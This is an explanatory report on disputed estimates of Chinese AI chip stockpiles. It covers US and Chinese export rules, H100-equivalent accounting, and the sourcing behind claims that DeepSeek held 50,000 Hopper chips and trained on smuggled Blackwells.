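# Disputed estimates of concealed Chinese AI chip stockpiles

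## Which chips are in dispute, and how are they counted?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips. Chinese companies have kept releasing competitive AI models, and since early 2025 American executives, officials and analysts have alleged that some of these companies hold, or have used, far more of the restricted chips than they acknowledge. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, faces a related allegation that it obtained millions of pieces of silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through an intermediary. No public register records such chips, so analysts estimate the totals from court papers, company accounts and interviews with brokers, and their estimates vary widely. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the smuggled computing power in China at the end of 2025 was between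 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents".

Much of that spread comes from thin evidence, but some of the wider confusion is because people count different chips, use different units, and mean different things when they say China "has" a chip.

### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs text through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts every weight slightly, and repeats this over trillions of words. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and much of it can be done at the same time, so developers use chips with thousands of small arithmetic units. These chips are usually called GPUs (graphics processing units, after their original purpose). A single chip would need centuries to train a large model and could not hold all its weights in memory, so developers connect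 thousands of chips and split the work among them.

When a chip serves users, which engineers call inference, the model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and the chip has to fetch weights from memory again at each step. So the limit on inference is usually memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor, while the limit on training is usually arithmetic speed. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) bases much of its analysis on this difference. It was published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that argues against such sales.

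More chips let a developer train a larger model, or train the same one faster, while also running experiments and serving customers. For scale, IFP lists Colossus, the computing cluster of the American developer xAI, as having 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s in June 2025.

### The chips that recur

Nvidia, the American market leader, designs most of the chips in dispute and has TSMC make them. Huawei designs the Ascend line. In the table, speed means a chip's peak rate of arithmetic on 8-bit numbers relative to an H100, which can perform about 2,000 trillion such operations a second.

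| Chip | Speed (H100 = 1) | Memory | When US rules allowed its sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.3 | 40 or 80 GB | Freely until autumn 2022 |
| H100 | 1 | 80 GB | Only with a licence since October 2022, about when it first shipped |
| H800 | 1 | 80 GB | About March to October 2023 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 96 GB | February 2024 to April 2025; with a licence since then |
| H200 | 1 | 141 GB | With a licence, following a US decision of December 2025 |
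| B200, B300 | about 2.3 | about 190 GB, about 290 GB | At no time |
| GB200, GB300 | about 2.5 per GPU | as B200, B300 | At no time |
| Ascend 910B | about 0.4 | 64 GB | Huawei's own product, on sale in China |
| Ascend 910C | about 0.75 | 128 GB | Huawei's own product, on sale in China |

The A100 belongs to the generation before Hopper. Nvidia launched Hopper in 2022, and the H100, H200, H800 and H20 are all Hopper chips. Chips whose names start with B or GB belong to the next generation, Blackwell. A GB200 joins two Blackwell GPUs to one ordinary processor, and Nvidia mostly sells it in racks of 72 GPUs.

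A count of Blackwell GPUs can be off by a factor of two because each GPU contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025. Epoch AI interprets this as 3 million GPUs, since Huang was counting dies. The Ascend 910C also contains two dies, both of the 910B type.

Huawei's Ascend chips are part of the dispute, even though they can be bought and sold in China without US permission. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department concluded that Huawei had developed the chips in violation of US controls and warned that using them would also be a violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

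### Four years of American rules

The October 2022 controls restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of the connection between chips, according to written testimony to Congress by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Nvidia kept the processing power but slowed the connection, turning the A100 into the A800 and the H100 into the H800, which on paper computes as fast as the original. IFP's *The H20 Problem* estimates that Chinese firms could buy H800s for nearly seven months before the US government closed the loophole.

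In October 2023, the United States changed its export controls to use a different test, "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second (in trillions) by the number of bits in each operation. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) gives the new limits as 4,800, or 1,600 for a chip that also has high performance for its area. An H100 and an H800 both score about 15,800, so the H800's slower connection to other chips no longer exempted it. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400, and began shipping it in February 2024.

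In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for H20 exports as well, and exports halted. In July it assured Nvidia that sales could resume, and in August it formally approved them on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

The administration loosened controls more substantially on 8 December 2025, when it approved sales of the H200, which is about six times as fast as the H20. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the rule that followed on 13 January. Officials would review applications case by case. Total shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, and sellers had to identify the eventual users of the chips. The chips also had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States on their way from Taiwan, so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The rule also covers comparable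 accelerators, which should include the H100, judging by its speed. Sales of Blackwell chips were still not allowed. A month before the H200 decision, the administration had refused to allow even the B30A, a planned Blackwell with one die instead of two.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). As of late 2026, H200s may still lawfully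 go to approved Chinese buyers, but Nvidia is not shipping any.

### Beijing's limits

China's government also restricts these chips, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors. By October 2025 its regulators had banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another cut-down Nvidia product, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). When the H200 became available, officials reportedly tied some import approvals to purchases of domestic chips. The first H200 deliveries came in August 2026 under case-by-case import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, and that most had to stay outside the mainland.

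About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November 2026, according to two unnamed people whom Reuters interviewed for AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper chips sold for an average of $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. At those prices, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 80,000 to 110,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost at least $13 billion. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the two sources may have had the number wrong. Reuters did not explain the discrepancy. A hidden stockpile would be even harder to count than these licensed chips in a known city.

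Scarcity has also driven up unofficial prices. One of Reuters' sources said that by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. A Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan.

A Chinese lab with undeclared Nvidia chips may have reason to hide them from both the US and Chinese governments. Sources told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. Such chips could have left Nvidia under a valid US licence and still lack Chinese permission to enter. A lab that keeps quiet about its hardware might be concealing a breach of US law or avoiding trouble at home for buying foreign chips, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

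### The H100-equivalent

Estimates of mixed chip stocks usually use a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Epoch chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

Take 10,000 H20s. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a bank's collection of charts, gives total processing performance of 2,400 for the H20 and 15,800 for the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. Dividing one by the other gives 0.15, so:

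10,000 H20s × 0.15 = 1,500 H100e

Converting chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) can greatly change a headline figure. According to Epoch, China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 ban. At around $12,000 each, that is about 1.5 million chips, but only about 220,000 H100e. Converting Blackwells raises the count instead. Epoch counts one batch of 50,000 allegedly diverted chips, four-fifths of them Blackwells, as 111,000 H100e. Colossus had 230,000 chips in June 2025, or about 275,000 H100e. The world's total had passed 15 million H100e by the time Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

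These figures compare only the chips' specified arithmetic speed, which Epoch calls an imperfect proxy. The measure understates the H20 in particular. Nvidia cut that chip's arithmetic speed but left it with slightly more memory bandwidth than an H100, so in the part of serving a model that is limited by memory bandwidth, 10,000 H20s perform much more like 10,000 H100s than like 1,500. An H200 counts as exactly one H100e despite its larger and faster memory. The measure overstates the Ascend 910C, because the chip's 0.75 rating comes from its specification sheet and IFP describes Huawei's chips as less reliable in practice, with software prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters.

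The choice of 8-bit arithmetic also affects the count, because Blackwells can calculate with 4-bit numbers and Hoppers cannot. A B300 is three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. IFP estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain either 21 or 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026, depending only on which number format is assumed for the Blackwells. IFP thought in late 2025 that most training did not yet use the 4-bit format, which is a fair reason to keep the 8-bit unit for chips already in China.

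### Four ways to "have" a chip

A Chinese lab might buy 100,000 H200s, of which 10,000 reach its data centres on the mainland and the rest sit in a Hong Kong warehouse. It might also rent 20,000 Blackwells in Malaysia and train its newest model on 5,000 of them. A journalist could truthfully report that the lab has bought 100,000 chips, holds 10,000 in mainland China, rents 20,000 abroad, or used 5,000 to train its model. If journalists wrote only that the lab "has" each of these numbers of chips, their reports would contradict one another.

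Sales records count purchases. Epoch's sales figures cover chips that are ready to install, some of which may wait months before anyone switches them on. Smuggling estimates are meant to count holdings, meaning chips physically in China. A count of holdings also has to specify both owner and location, because servers that a Chinese company owns in Singapore count toward the company's stock but not China's.

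A lab that rents chips does not possess them, so it could train on thousands of Blackwells for months and truthfully deny having any. Renting was generally lawful, subject to checks on the user and the use, when Epoch wrote in April 2026. In *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Didi Tang (2026) reported new restrictions on renting that November.

The number of chips in one training run is usually the smallest of the four and the one developers publish most readily. It leaves out chips that were serving customers at the time and chips that ran earlier experiments and failed attempts. For a similar reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the computing power a developer uses from what it owns. A published figure for a single run gives a minimum, but not a maximum, for the number of chips a lab had access to at the time.

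## Where does the figure of 50,000 DeepSeek chips come from, and does it hold up?

DeepSeek is an AI developer in Hangzhou that the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in May 2023 and funded without outside investors. In late December 2024 it released its V3 model, and in January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Both came close to leading American models on many tests. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at less than $6 million, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% soon after R1 came out.

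Many people in the American industry did not believe that DeepSeek had done this with the few thousand chips it described, and they cited a figure of 50,000 instead. Some meant 50,000 H100s, and others meant 50,000 Hopper chips of various kinds. A congressional committee later used 60,000, which adds High-Flyer's older chips. Every version with a known origin goes back to one analyst.

### From a guess to a statement on television

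Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. In November 2024 he posted on Twitter that DeepSeek had "over 50k Hopper GPUs". The newsletter ChinaTalk repeated the number as Patel's "best guess" in the introduction to *Deepseek*, its translated interview with the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, but did not explain how Patel had reached it. ChinaTalk compared this with the 10,000 A100s that DeepSeek acknowledged and called the difference in computing power "orders of magnitude". That was an overstatement, because even if every Hopper had been an H100, the gap in arithmetic speed would have been a factor of about 17.

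On 23 January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data-labelling company Scale AI, gave the number to a much larger audience on CNBC. "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," he said, according to GoTranscript's transcript. He added that DeepSeek could not talk about them because of the US export controls. Wang did not say where his understanding came from. He was not a neutral party, since Scale AI had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement that week urging America to win "the AI war".

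Four days later, Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview, according to *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (McKenna, 2025). Musk, who owns a competing AI developer, xAI, gave no source either. Sherwood News' *The trillion dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek’s Nvidia GPUs* described most of the industry's suspicions as apparently "just speculation".

The technology newsletter Stratechery guessed that Wang was repeating Patel's post and had turned "Hopper" into "H100". heise online's *DeepSeek* suggested the same misunderstanding. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the mistake is easy to make, and another chief executive, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, admitted to it in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He too had said "50,000 H100's" in interviews, because he assumed that the reports meant the H100, by far the best-known Hopper chip.

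Nvidia responded to this first round of claims by calling DeepSeek's advances "fully export control compliant". It was describing how DeepSeek had made its models and did not say how many chips DeepSeek owned.

### SemiAnalysis's breakdown

On 31 January 2025, SemiAnalysis published *DeepSeek Debates*, in which Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek could draw on about 50,000 Hopper GPUs. They warned that this was "not the same as 50,000 H100" and believed that the total included about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 A100s in 2021.

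Most later retellings add 30,000 H20s, a number that does not appear in the report's public text. Patel and colleagues wrote only that DeepSeek had "orders for many more H20's", at a time when Nvidia had made more than a million of them in nine months. The 30,000 appears in heise online's summary of SemiAnalysis's figures, and it is also what remains after subtracting the other two kinds of chip from 50,000. It is therefore a fair reading of what SemiAnalysis believed, but it is unclear how many of these H20s DeepSeek had received by January 2025 and how many were still on order.

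| Chip | SemiAnalysis's count | H100e | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | about 3,000 | Lawful: High-Flyer bought them before any controls |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Lawful if shipped before the ban of October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Lawful until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Never lawful to ship to China without a licence |

The three Hopper rows come to 50,000 chips but only 24,500 H100e:

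10,000 + 10,000 + (30,000 × 0.15) = 24,500

SemiAnalysis's estimate, probably the source of Wang's number, gives DeepSeek about half the arithmetic speed that his wording implied. Including the A100s raises the total to the equivalent of roughly 27,500 H100s. The gap is narrower for serving users, and Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had found H20s more efficient than H100s at that work. Someone who cared only about how many people DeepSeek could serve might defend 50,000 as a rough equivalent, but Wang was talking about banned H100s.

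SemiAnalysis offered little public evidence for the count. Patel and colleagues stated it as a belief, cited no shipping records or named sources, and referred readers who wanted more detail to their Accelerator Model, a product they sell. SemiAnalysis tracks the chip supply chain and may well have good contacts, so its estimate deserves more weight than a remark on television, but outsiders cannot check it.

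In the same report, SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. According to heise online, the $1.6 billion is what the servers for 60,000 GPUs would cost, so it depends on the chip count and can't confirm it. Newspapers often quoted the cost figures beside the count as if one supported the other.

Patel and colleagues were "confident" of a much lower sum, an investment in GPUs of more than $500 million. At Epoch AI's average Hopper prices for 2025, $500 million would buy between 17,000 and 23,000 chips, enough to cover the H100s and H800s in the table with little or nothing left for H20s.

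SemiAnalysis also wrote that DeepSeek had "access" to the chips, which is a looser claim than ownership. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the GPUs. The two are separate companies on paper, but Liang heads the fund and effectively controls DeepSeek, according to CyberScoop, so it makes sense to count their chips together. However, they used the chips for trading as well as for AI, so probably not all of them were available for training models.

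### How much of it was illegal?

By SemiAnalysis's figures, DeepSeek and High-Flyer could have bought five-sixths of their chips without anyone breaking American law. The timing is tightest for the H800s, because Nvidia could sell them to China for only seven months, and DeepSeek was founded in the middle of that period. But High-Flyer had been buying GPUs for years, and Sherwood News concluded that DeepSeek seemed to have acquired its H800s during those months.

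The remaining 10,000 chips in the estimate are H100s, which make up a fifth of the Hoppers by number and about two-fifths by computing power. Amodei reasoned that any H100s DeepSeek had "must have been smuggled", because the chip had been under export controls from the start. heise online says they came from the grey market.

DeepSeek could also have had access to some of the 10,000 H100s without anyone smuggling them into China, for example by renting them in a data centre in Southeast Asia. In early 2025 a Chinese company could lawfully rent H100s in most other countries, and SemiAnalysis described the GPUs as "geographically distributed to an extent". However, SemiAnalysis also wrote that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres and does not rely on outside providers.

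Even IFP, which argues for tighter controls, wrote that the "vast majority" of the chips behind V3 and R1 were H800s and H20s that American companies had sold freely.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek has never published the size of its fleet. What it has published concerns particular jobs, and the best known of these is the final training run of V3. In the V3 paper, which Stratechery quotes at length, DeepSeek's researchers described a cluster of 2,048 H800s and divided the work as follows:

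| Stage | H800 hours |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, in which the model learns from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) | 2,664,000 |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 |
| Post-training, which makes it more useful to users | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

The total of 2.788 million chip-hours comes to about 1,360 hours, or 57 days, on 2,048 chips. The researchers assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour, which puts the cost at $5.576 million. This is a notional rent, since DeepSeek ran the job on its own cluster and did not claim to have paid anybody that sum. The researchers also stated that the figure left out "prior research and ablation experiments". In an ablation experiment, engineers remove one part of a design to see how much it contributes.

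Most of the coverage left out that caveat. Gavin Baker, an investor quoted by McKenna, compared citing the headline cost to asking Mrs Lincoln how she had liked the play. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), in *DeepSeek*, pointed to the hundreds of experiments before the final run. It also made a small mistake in writing that the figure left out post-training, which the table shows was included.

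The number of hours is believable. Stratechery compared the size of the model and its training text with the speed of the chips, and found that 2.8 million hours were enough. It also argued that the engineering made sense only on H800s. DeepSeek's programmers had set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip to manage communication between chips, which is where Nvidia had weakened the H800. A company free to use H100s would probably have built a bigger cluster instead.

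This is good evidence that V3 trained on H800s. It also counts against Wang's version, because a lab with 50,000 H100s would have had little reason to work around the H800's weakness. It is weaker evidence against SemiAnalysis's version, in which DeepSeek had only 10,000 H100s, shared them with a hedge fund and perhaps kept them at several sites.

DeepSeek took longer to disclose the hardware used for R1. The paper released with the model did not mention computing power, and Patel and colleagues wrote that this was "not an accident", because a figure would have shown that DeepSeek had more GPUs than its story suggested. In a revised version published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers reported that they had turned V3 into R1 on 512 H800s at a cost of $294,000. At $2 an hour, that is about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly a twentieth of V3's total. They also acknowledged using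 A100s for earlier experiments on smaller models. The reported figure for R1 is far smaller than SemiAnalysis's remark had led readers to expect, though it too leaves out earlier research.

At the end of February 2025, DeepSeek also disclosed that it used about 2,200 H800s to serve V3 and R1 to the public at the busiest time of day.

### Why 2,048 and 50,000 can both be true

A figure for one training run excludes the chips a lab uses for other work. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek's other work included several months developing multi-head latent attention, a technique that sharply reduces the memory V3 needs to serve each user, and some of the shared chips were apparently used to trade stocks. Amodei noted that American companies also own many more chips than they use to train their best-known models, and sometimes use them for larger models that are not ready or need a second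 attempt.

If SemiAnalysis was right about the 10,000 H800s, V3's final training run used a fifth of them for eight weeks. It need not have used any H100s or H20s. The V3 paper could therefore be completely true even if DeepSeek owned 50,000 Hoppers.

DeepSeek could equally have owned far fewer chips, because the disclosed jobs did not all happen at once. Amodei dates V3's training to November and December 2024, and the serving figure is from the following February, so the same 2,200 or so H800s could in principle have trained V3, then R1, and then served the public. Everything DeepSeek has disclosed is compatible with a fleet of about 2,200 H800s and 10,000 A100s, or roughly 5,000 H100e. This minimum is almost certainly too low for a company that was running experiments all year, but nothing in the disclosures requires a number anywhere near 50,000.

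DeepSeek's other public statements do not narrow the range much. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek boasted in job advertisements of access to "10,000s" of GPUs without limits on use. That could describe 50,000 Hoppers, or the known A100s plus a modest number of H800s. Liang told his interviewer in July 2024 that bans on shipments of advanced chips were the problem, and that money never had been. He could have said this sincerely even with 50,000 chips if his American competitors had 100,000.

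DeepSeek's slow service is equally ambiguous evidence of how many chips it has. *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) found that users of DeepSeek's own service waited many seconds for the first word of a reply, then received the rest at about 25 tokens a second. The company was grouping very large numbers of requests together to serve them with as few chips as possible. Zhou and colleagues think it did this to keep the rest of its chips for research. If so, the 2,200 serving chips are a poor guide to the total. But a company with few chips of any kind would run its service in the same way.

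### What others did with the number

Amodei handled the figure more carefully than most. He wrote that "we can't be certain it is true", described the mix of chips correctly, and put their cost at about $1 billion. He was defending the export controls. If DeepSeek had 50,000 Hoppers, he argued, its success did not show that a lab could do without large numbers of chips. He added that the controls were not designed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips from getting through, since $1 billion of trade can be hidden, though hiding $100 billion is hard.

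He also guessed that DeepSeek was within a factor of two or three of the large American companies, and gave xAI's Colossus as an example. His comparison counts chips but ignores their speed. Colossus had 100,000 H100s at the time, according to Sherwood News, so it was about four times as powerful as DeepSeek's 24,500 H100e.

The House Select Committee on China used SemiAnalysis's work more boldly in an April 2025 report on DeepSeek. According to the committee's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), DeepSeek was reportedly developed using more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may have been obtained in circumvention" of US controls. The 60,000 is SemiAnalysis's 50,000 Hoppers plus the 10,000 A100s. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the committee credited SemiAnalysis for the figure and added that DeepSeek had "thousands" more H20s on order.

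The committee, which had no independent count, changed SemiAnalysis's claim in two ways. SemiAnalysis had written of chips that DeepSeek could use, while the committee wrote of chips used to develop DeepSeek's AI. The committee also placed all 60,000 under the heading of illicit procurement, which cast doubt on chips that SemiAnalysis largely regarded as legal purchases.

The committee asked Nvidia for details of all sales since 2020 of more than 499 AI chips to customers in 11 Asian countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, according to PYMNTS. Nvidia said on the day of the report that it strictly followed the rules.

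In July 2025, just after the administration decided to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, used another part of the estimate. He objected that DeepSeek had access to roughly 30,000 H20s, according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). Nvidia had been free to sell these chips, which was why he wanted the rule changed. In a House Select Committee on China (2025) letter that month, he wrote that H20s had "directly enabled the development" of R1. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that it had trained R1 on H800s.

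### The State Department's version

In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had "sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls". This is the one allegation that may rest on separate evidence, but the official spoke anonymously, gave no number, and declined to say whether the attempt had succeeded. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* has the full account.

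Three other people familiar with the matter told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s obtained after the ban, but far fewer than 50,000. This is the best evidence against Wang's figure and the best public evidence that DeepSeek had any banned chips. "Far fewer" is consistent with SemiAnalysis's figure of 10,000, but also with 1,000. Reuters could not verify the number.

Nvidia's answer was more specific this time. "Our review indicates that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100," a spokesman said. Nvidia did not explain what it had reviewed. The company knows who first bought a chip from it, but may not know who bought it afterwards. The spokesman also mentioned only what DeepSeek had used, so the statement could be true of V3 and R1 even if DeepSeek had H100s for other work.

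In January 2026 Moolenaar released some of what his committee had learned from Nvidia's internal documents. His letter to the commerce secretary (House Select Committee on China, 2026) quotes Nvidia employees as writing that V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". This may not be independent confirmation of DeepSeek's figure. The letter also quotes Nvidia staff as crediting an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", and those words appear in the V3 paper, in the same paragraph as the 2.788 million hours. Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek with its training efficiency and may have known the figure at first hand, or they may have copied it from the paper.

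Moolenaar's letter contains no count of the chips DeepSeek owns. Nvidia's sales records should show how many H800s and H20s went to High-Flyer, DeepSeek or their suppliers, which would test most of SemiAnalysis's estimate. Neither Nvidia nor the committee has published those records. The 10,000 H100s would be harder to trace this way, because the first buyer on record would have been someone else. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case that local media linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. No published document shows how many H100s DeepSeek received, whether they were in China, or who owned them.

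## Have Chinese labs used banned Blackwell chips?

DeepSeek could have lawfully bought most of the Hopper chips it allegedly has. Since December 2025, reporters and American officials have accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, of using banned Blackwell chips.

Nobody has reported a US licence to ship Blackwells to China, so a Blackwell in a Chinese data centre is almost certainly there illegally, whoever owns or uses it. Renting one in Thailand was generally lawful before the new restrictions of November 2026. Some of the accusations mix chips located in China with chips rented abroad.

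### The dismantled servers

The Information, an American technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on "several thousand" Blackwells that smugglers had brought into China. It cited six unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed the report on 10 December.

The sources said the servers first went legally to data centres in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. Once the servers had passed inspection, dealers took them apart, moved the parts through customs under false pretences and rebuilt the machines in China. They preferred servers with eight chips, which are easier to carry and maintain than Nvidia's racks of 72.

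According to The Decoder, DeepSeek also has a reason to want Blackwells in particular, because they have hardware that speeds up sparse attention, a technique DeepSeek uses to cut running costs. With sparse attention, the model looks back at only part of the earlier text when it writes the next word.

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no substantiation and received no tips about "phantom datacenters" built to deceive it and then moved elsewhere. "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive," its spokesperson said. The statement addressed the alleged smuggling method but did not deny that DeepSeek had Blackwells. Alleyne (2025), in *Nvidia Denies 'Far-Fetched' Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China's DeepSeek*, called the report unverified, but pointed out that US prosecutors had just exposed a smuggling operation involving more than $160 million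 of H100s and H200s. That case showed that large-scale smuggling was possible, even if nobody had documented this particular method.

### The official who named Inner Mongolia

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells. The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the US expected DeepSeek to remove "technical indicators" that might reveal its use of American chips. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) treated this as US government confirmation of The Information's story.

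The official alleged that DeepSeek had the chips in China, so if the official was right, somebody broke the rules. But the official would not say how the government knew, or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. American intelligence may have had its own evidence, or officials may have spoken to some of the same people as The Information. The prediction about technical indicators also makes the claim harder to test. A model with no trace of Blackwells would fit the prediction, but DeepSeek could also have trained such a model on other chips.

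Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department responded. The Chinese embassy in Washington complained in general terms about "expansive use of export controls."

Two former Biden administration officials treated the claim as established in the same article. Chris McGuire said that China's leading AI companies were "brazenly violating" the controls, and Saif Khan spoke of their "reliance on smuggled Blackwells". Both were arguing against H200 sales to China, which Trump had approved but which had stalled over their conditions. As with the 50,000 figure, people were using the claim in policy arguments before anyone had published evidence for it.

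### What DeepSeek said about V4

DeepSeek released a preview of the model, V4, on 24 April 2026, in a large version called Pro and a lighter one called Flash. It had trained both on more than 32 trillion tokens, over twice as many as it used for V3.

News reports disagreed about the role of Huawei's chips in training DeepSeek's V4 model. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train the model. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which draws on Reuters, instead attributes the statement to Huawei, which said only that its chips were used for part of Flash's training. DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia chips. The Daily Star's version is more likely to be right, since Fortune mentioned the training only in passing, in a paragraph about share prices. Quartz (2026) concluded that outsiders did not know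 how the work had been split.

According to Cheng (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia reliance*, DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that it had used both Nvidia GPUs and Ascends to validate its method of dividing the model among chips. Testing the method on a chip does not show that DeepSeek trained the model on it. According to a summary by the website 4o4-ai, The Register took the passage to be about serving users and perhaps the later stages of training.

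*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also contains weak evidence about which chips DeepSeek used. Both V3 and V4 are divided into many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The experts are spread over many machines, so the chips constantly send data to one another. In V3, DeepSeek limited how many machines a token could be sent to, which eased the load on the H800's weakened connections. In V4, it removed the limit and redesigned how it splits up the work. Either better-connected chips or better software could have made this change practical.

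DeepSeek also reportedly tried to train on Huawei's chips and gave up. 4o4-ai says that problems with chip quality, slow connections between chips and immature software drove DeepSeek back to Nvidia, but it is a minor site repeating older reports, and it does not say that the model was V4. The Decoder mentioned similar trouble in its article on the smuggling allegation. If these reports are right, DeepSeek had a strong motive to find Nvidia chips, but the reports don't show that it obtained Blackwells.

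The first published technical evidence came in November 2026. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Will DePue of Unemployment Labs, reported that numerical patterns in the weights of both V4 versions match Blackwell chips. The patterns cannot show where the chips were.

### The leaked investor meeting

In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, privately answered investors' questions for about four hours, and a transcript then spread online. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) examined the transcript's technical statements in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, and that these were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series GPUs.

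The meeting almost certainly took place. Bloomberg reported on 25 July that DeepSeek had paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated that confidential discussions had become public. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cites two people with knowledge of what Liang told investors, and their account matches the transcript in having him discuss a shift to Huawei. The gist of the transcript is therefore probably authentic, but the support for any single figure in it is weaker because the text passed through unknown hands.

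Liang's figure of 4,000 was the Nvidia equivalent of a number of Huawei chips, not a count of Blackwells that DeepSeek had. His conversion is reasonable for serving users, where Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one B300 does the work of three to five Ascends. For training, they put it at eight or ten Ascends, because the chips have to exchange updates continuously and Huawei's large clusters lose more time to delays and failures. At that ratio, 16,000 Ascends would train a model about as fast as 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

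That might have been nearly enough for V4. Unemployment Labs estimates that the final run for Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months. However, The Information's two sources said that Liang expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, which would be odd if DeepSeek had already done V4's main training on Huawei hardware. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that the Huawei fleet could serve DeepSeek's users and handle much of its post-training, but that nothing proves it was used in pre-training. In their view, DeepSeek still appears to reserve Nvidia hardware for its most important runs.

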